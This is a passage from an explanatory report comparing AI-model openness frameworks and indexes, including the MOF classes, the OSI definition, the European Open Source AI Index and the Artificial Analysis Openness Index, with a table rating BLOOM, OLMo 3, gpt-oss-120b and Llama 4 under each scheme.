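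The OSI was an early user of the framework, but it took only the component list, not the classes. When the paper appeared in March 2024, the OSI was drafting its Open Source AI Definition, and an organiser explained on its forum that the components in draft 0.0.6 came from the paper (*Where to find the description of the "components"*). One reader pointed out that the paper itself had a non-commercial licence. Model documentation under such a licence could not count towards an MOF class. LF AI & Data released the later specification under a licence that allows commercial use.

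Passing the Open Source Initiative (OSI) checklist does not correspond to reaching a particular MOF class. The OSI requires data preprocessing code, which the MOF requires only in Class I. Every MOF class requires a model card and evaluation results, which are optional for the OSI. A Class II model can therefore fail the OSI checklist because it lacks preprocessing code, and a model that passes can fail to qualify even for Class III because it lacks a model card.

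LF AI & Data released a beta version of the MOT at a conference in Paris. The beta had 16 questions for developers to answer. Developers now submit models through GitHub, where anyone can propose corrections to existing entries. The tool accepts an open licence of the wrong type, such as a software licence on weights, but shows a warning. LF AI & Data lists all submitted models but gives badges only to those that qualify for a class.

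Le Hors presented the MOT in May 2026 as a way to fight openwashing. His slides give several reasons why developers' claims of openness fail: they withhold components such as datasets, attach acceptable-use policies to weights, or illegally convert a restrictive licence into an open one. The MOT can expose the first two from a correctly completed form, but someone has to look up the base model's licence to catch the third.

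OpenMDW, a licence the Linux Foundation launched with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025, simplifies the licence check because it can cover a whole release. White and colleagues call it "the first permissive open license for AI models" in their abstract for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It is the first only among licences written specifically for models, because developers had long released weights under permissive licences such as MIT.

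On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that Nvidia had adopted OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron families, which include models for robotics, quantum computing and AI agents. Nvidia would still have to publish the required documentation to reach Class III, and its code and data to go higher. Code under OpenMDW-1.1 also does not strictly meet the MOF's licensing rule until the OSI approves the licence.

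### Self-reporting and safety

Developers classify their own models, which gives them an opportunity to exaggerate. White and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on honesty, but argue that a false claim will harm the developer's reputation and that the community can dispute it. This is a reasonable answer for simple facts, because anyone can see whether a dataset is online or read the licence on a set of weights. It works less well when the rules are unclear. Aquila-VL-2B got a class that the wording does not support, and this did not require dishonesty. BAAI disclosed the base model, and LF AI & Data, which maintains the rules, endorsed the rating.

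The framework also leaves out safety (including bias and fairness), security, privacy and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so a model could reach Class I and still be dangerous or unfair. White and colleagues reply that other methods suit these problems better, and that publishing models and data lets outsiders check for harm. The Generative AI Commons has since written a separate framework for responsible AI, whose nine principles include safety, privacy and fairness.

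Assessing openness and safety separately is sensible because good documentation could make up for poor safety in a single grade. The argument that openness allows outside checks is strongest for Class I, where auditors can examine the training data. In Class III, they have the weights and the developer's description of the data, but not necessarily the data itself or the code used to test the model.

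## Indexes that score openness component by component

Composite scores give developers credit for partial releases, which the MOF's classes do not. A rater chooses which components to count, rates each on a scale such as closed, partial and open, weights the ratings, and adds them up. Two live indexes, the European Open Source AI Index and the Artificial Analysis Openness Index, work this way but use different components, scales and weights.

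In an earlier study, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues rated the components of 40 language models from 2019 to 2023 and reported the results for each component separately. They placed code and data on five-level scales, from unreleased to free of restrictions. They scored licences out of five, with one point each for allowing research use, commercial use, modification, copyright in derivative works, and release of those works under a different licence. Developers had released weights and inference code about half the time, but had mostly withheld training data and safety tests.

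Even this simple points system involves a judgement. "Copyleft" licences, which require anyone who redistributes a modified program to pass on the same rights, would lose the fifth point, although the OSI approves several of them as fully open source.

### The European Open Source AI Index

In July 2023, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, launched a public table called Opening Up ChatGPT. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe it as the first global openness index for language models tuned to follow instructions. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) set out its method in *Rethinking open source generative AI* and applied it to 40 text generators and six image generators. They rated each model on 14 equally weighted dimensions, giving 1 point for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed. Each judgement links to public evidence, so outsiders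 can contest it.

The pair relaunched the table in February 2025 as the European Open Source AI Index. It now has 12 dimensions:

- **Availability:** the training code, and separately the data and the weights of the base model and of the version that people use.
- **Documentation:** accounts of the code and of the hardware architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet.
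- **Access:** licences.

In June 2025 the European Open Source AI Index also rated whether a developer offered a packaged release and an API. The licence test requires OSI-approved licences for the whole project, including the data sources and training code.

The index rates base and end-user models separately, which helps it score derived models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, made Tülu by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further, and the separate ratings let Ai2 earn credit for its own data without getting any for Meta's. In the August 2026 list, Tülu is 33rd and Llama 3.1 is 89th, while OLMo, which Ai2 trained from scratch, is fourth. The MOF does not rate base and end-user models separately, which is how Aquila-VL-2B could reach Class I without public data for its base model. Where a model has no separate base, however, the index copies the end-user ratings into the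 base dimensions, so the same data and weights count twice.

The European Open Source AI Index listed 123 entries on 27 August 2026. The first four were YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence; Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative; BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions; and OLMo. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, was last. Small differences in position may mean little, because models with equal scores still appear one after another. The index's *OLMo* entry supports its high position with links to the datasets for both stages of training, both sets of weights, the training code, a detailed preprint, and the Apache 2.0 licence.

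Liesenfeld and Dingemanse built their framework partly in response to the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. The draft exempted models under a free and open licence from detailed technical documentation and required only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. They argued that if the licence alone determined who qualified, a company could release its weights, the part outsiders find hardest to interpret, under an open licence and get the legal benefits while keeping everything else secret. They compared this to fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and then weakened its standards. The final Act's exemption doesn't depend on publishing training data either, so their objection still largely applies.

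Openwashing may mislead some audiences less than others. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found that members knew well what "open" releases left out but still valued the releases for what they could do with them. But those users are unusually well informed. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite headlines in *Wired* and *Fortune* that repeated Meta's description of Llama 3 as open source.

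### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its openness index on 1 December 2025. The company's staff rate six components from 0 to 3, using only what the developer has made public. Artificial Analysis (2025) does not presume a higher score is always better, since safety, competition or the law may justify withholding something.

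| Component | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | Closed, no API | Closed, API hides some output | Closed, API shows all output | Downloadable |
| Weights: licence | Closed, or no commercial use | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Data: access | Little or no disclosure | Some detail on sources | Full account, substantial part shared | All shared |
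| Data: licence | No commercial use, or little shared | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Method: disclosure | Little or none | Architecture | Some further detail | All key details |
| Method: code and licence | No code | Software frameworks named and available | Full training code or guide | The same, with commercial use allowed |

The company rates data separately for pre-training, the long first stage on general material, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason. It averages the two, adds the six results and converts the sum to a scale of 100:

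Score = 100 × (weights access + weights licence + average data access + average data licence + method disclosure + method code) ÷ 18

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* gives every rating needed to work out the score for OLMo 3:

1. The weights are downloadable (3) under a licence without meaningful limits (3), which makes 6.
2. Ai2 shares all the data for both stages, so data access averages 3. The data licences require attribution, so they average 1. Data therefore adds 4.
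3. Ai2 discloses all key technical details (3) and releases the full training code for commercial use (3), which adds 6.
4. The total is 16 out of 18, or 88.9, which rounds to 89.

In early December 2026, 14 models were tied for the top score of 89 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*. They came from Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models, and all lost the same two points for attribution requirements on their data. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed with 83. The lowest-scoring models, including OpenAI's o3, scored 6 because they earned only one point, for an API that hides some of the output.

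The rule for derived models leaves room for judgement, because Artificial Analysis states only that the base model "may" constrain the score. Ai2 built Molmo 7B-D, one of the 14 leaders, on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Molmo gets full marks for access to pre-training data even though Alibaba has not published Qwen2-7B's training data. Aquila-VL-2B's Class I rating has much the same problem. When a developer updates a model, Artificial Analysis counts only what the developer discloses about the new release, although the developer may declare that some components have not changed.

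### Four models under five schemes

In this table, "published" means that a scheme's own makers gave the verdict, and "derived" means that it was worked out for this report from the scheme's rules. Positions in the European index follow the order of its August 2026 list.

| Model | Release gradient | G7 label | MOF class | European index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Fully open (published) | Weights Available AI (derived) | "Source-available" (published), so no class (derived) | 3rd of 123, as BLOOMZ (published) | Not in the top 15 (published) |
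| OLMo 3 | Fully open (derived) | Open Source AI with Open Data (derived) | Class I, if all checkpoints, logs and evaluation files are public (derived) | 4th (published) | 89 (published) |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Downloadable (derived) | Open Weights AI (derived) | Probably none (derived) | 61st (published) | At least 33 (derived) |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Downloadable (derived) | Weights Available AI (derived) | None (derived) | 86th (published) | At least 22 (derived) |

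The two minimum scores count only the published ratings for weights, so any points for data or method would raise them.

The schemes differ most in how they rate BLOOM. BigScience, an international research project, published BLOOM's training code under Apache 2.0, documented the data in detail and wrote several peer-reviewed papers. But it released the weights under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids certain harmful uses. Solaiman's levels don't depend on licences, so BLOOM counts as fully open. White and colleagues call a model open only if its licence puts no restrictions on later use, so they class BLOOM as source-available, a term from software for code that people may read but not use freely. The licence is only one of 12 dimensions in the European index, so BLOOMZ could score nothing for it and still rank near the top.

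In a guide for the index, Dingemanse (2024) goes further than the ranking and calls the claim that BLOOMZ is open source "well-founded", while acknowledging that OSI-approved licences do not cover all of it. The claim is false by the OSI's definition. The endorsement is awkward for an index designed to expose loose uses of "open source", although BLOOMZ's developers disclosed far more than Meta did about Llama.

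The deeper disagreement is over restrictions meant to prevent harm. RAIL requires users to state clearly that a text is machine-generated, whereas Llama's licence only forbids them to pass it off as human, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider a much weaker requirement. White and colleagues consider a model less than open if it carries either restriction. A working group of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that certifies open technology, also recommended against accepting RAIL, partly because it is hard to enforce. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues point out in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that the group offered no other way to govern what people do with a model after its release.

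Whether BLOOM or gpt-oss-120b ranks as more open depends on the scheme. The G7 ministers sort first by licence, so gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are under Apache 2.0, gets the higher label. The European index puts BLOOMZ 58 places above gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI disclosed little else. Artificial Analysis gives gpt-oss-120b no points for data, and the model probably lacks the data card that even MOF Class III requires. A company that wants to build a product may reasonably prefer gpt-oss-120b, but someone studying how training data affect a model would learn much more from BLOOM.

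Llama 4 and gpt-oss-120b share a level on Solaiman's gradient because anyone can download both. They get different G7 labels because of Meta's restrictive licence, which also excludes Llama 4 from every MOF class. BLOOM and Llama 4 are 83 places apart in the European index but share the lowest G7 label because both have restrictive licences. OLMo 3 does well in all of these schemes because Ai2 published nearly everything and used an open licence for the weights.

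### Weights, totals and classes

When a rater adds up component scores, good documentation can offset missing data in the total. Suppose one developer releases weights, training code and all six kinds of documentation under open licences, but no data. If the European index's current dimensions counted equally, this developer's model would score 10 out of 12. A second developer who released all the data, weights and code under open licences, but no documentation, would score 6. The second case is extreme, because few developers would publish a huge dataset without describing it, but a researcher who needed to search the training data could use only the lower-scoring model.

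The Artificial Analysis formula is similarly odd in that it penalises requiring attribution twice as heavily as withholding some of the data. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL lost one point relative to OLMo 3 because Nvidia shared a substantial part of its data but not all of it. Both models lost two points because their data licences require attribution. This weighting might suit a company worried about compliance, but probably not an auditor.

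How an index weights its components therefore reflects a view of what openness is for. Half of the available points in the Artificial Analysis index fall under headings that include licences, compared with one dimension in 12 in the European index. The European index gives credit for peer-reviewed papers and datasheets, which have no category of their own in the Artificial Analysis index. Its makers also campaign for open data. In December 2025 they wrote that "Europe needs AI-ready data, not more weights" when they criticised the French company Mistral for releasing Large 3 without its training data.

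Index designers can decide how much each component counts by asking the people who will use the ratings. In *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) adapted Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's framework to models that generate music and surveyed 110 people in music-technology research. Respondents rated source code, training data and model weights as most relevant, so the team counted each twice. Model cards, datasheets and three other "desirable" items only break ties, so they cannot compensate for missing data. However, the respondents were mostly male academics in Europe and North America, and musicians or record companies might have chosen differently.

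White and colleagues argue that classes are "more meaningful than a calculated index" because they show developers which components to publish next. A class also guarantees a minimum level of openness. Any Class III model has openly licensed weights, for example, whereas a score of 67 could come from many combinations of component scores. When the Artificial Analysis index launched, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67 with downloadable weights and some shared data. A model with full marks for weights and method but none for data would score the same.

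Scores give credit for partial progress and distinguish between models that fall in the same class or in none. Releasing one more dataset can raise a model's score even if the model is still far from Class I. Users can also change how much each component counts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest giving training data more weight where it matters most. They warn that companies will lobby for whichever dimensions are easiest to satisfy.

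Classes are better for decisions that need a fixed minimum, such as whether a company may build on a model. For most other purposes, the separate ratings are more useful than a class or a total score. Both indexes publish these ratings, and the European index also lets users filter by dimension and download the scores.

### What component lists miss

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, argue that debate about AI has borrowed too much from open-source software. They used topic modelling, a statistical method for grouping texts by subject, on 224,123 article abstracts from many disciplines and identified 98 concepts of openness, including open access and open surgery. They sorted these concepts into three themes: interaction between inside and outside, freedom, and inclusiveness. The total of 98 depends partly on their method, which allowed at most two concepts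 for each of 80 topics. Some of the concepts have little to do with AI.

Their distinction between three ways of defining openness is more useful here. A definition can describe a thing's properties, the actions it allows, or the effects people hope for, such as transparency or wider participation. Component lists mostly record properties and permissions, on the assumption that the effects will follow. But Paris and colleagues point out that although anyone may in theory contribute to open-source software, sexism in its communities often keeps women out.

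In a July 2026 study of whether AI systems can be digital public goods (open technology that serves development goals), Stinckwich and colleagues recommend the MOF as a common vocabulary for describing openness, but not as a pass-or-fail test. A list of published components does not settle who is responsible when a model adapted by others causes harm, or how the people harmed can seek redress. It also does not provide computing power, local-language data or staff able to evaluate the model. Without these, a country may remain dependent on foreign suppliers even when the model is open.

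The study drew on 20 interviews and a survey of 37 people. Respondents in countries less prepared to adopt AI cared more about a system being free of charge than those in better-prepared countries did. The sample is too small to measure regional differences precisely, but the finding fits Solaiman's later work on accessibility.
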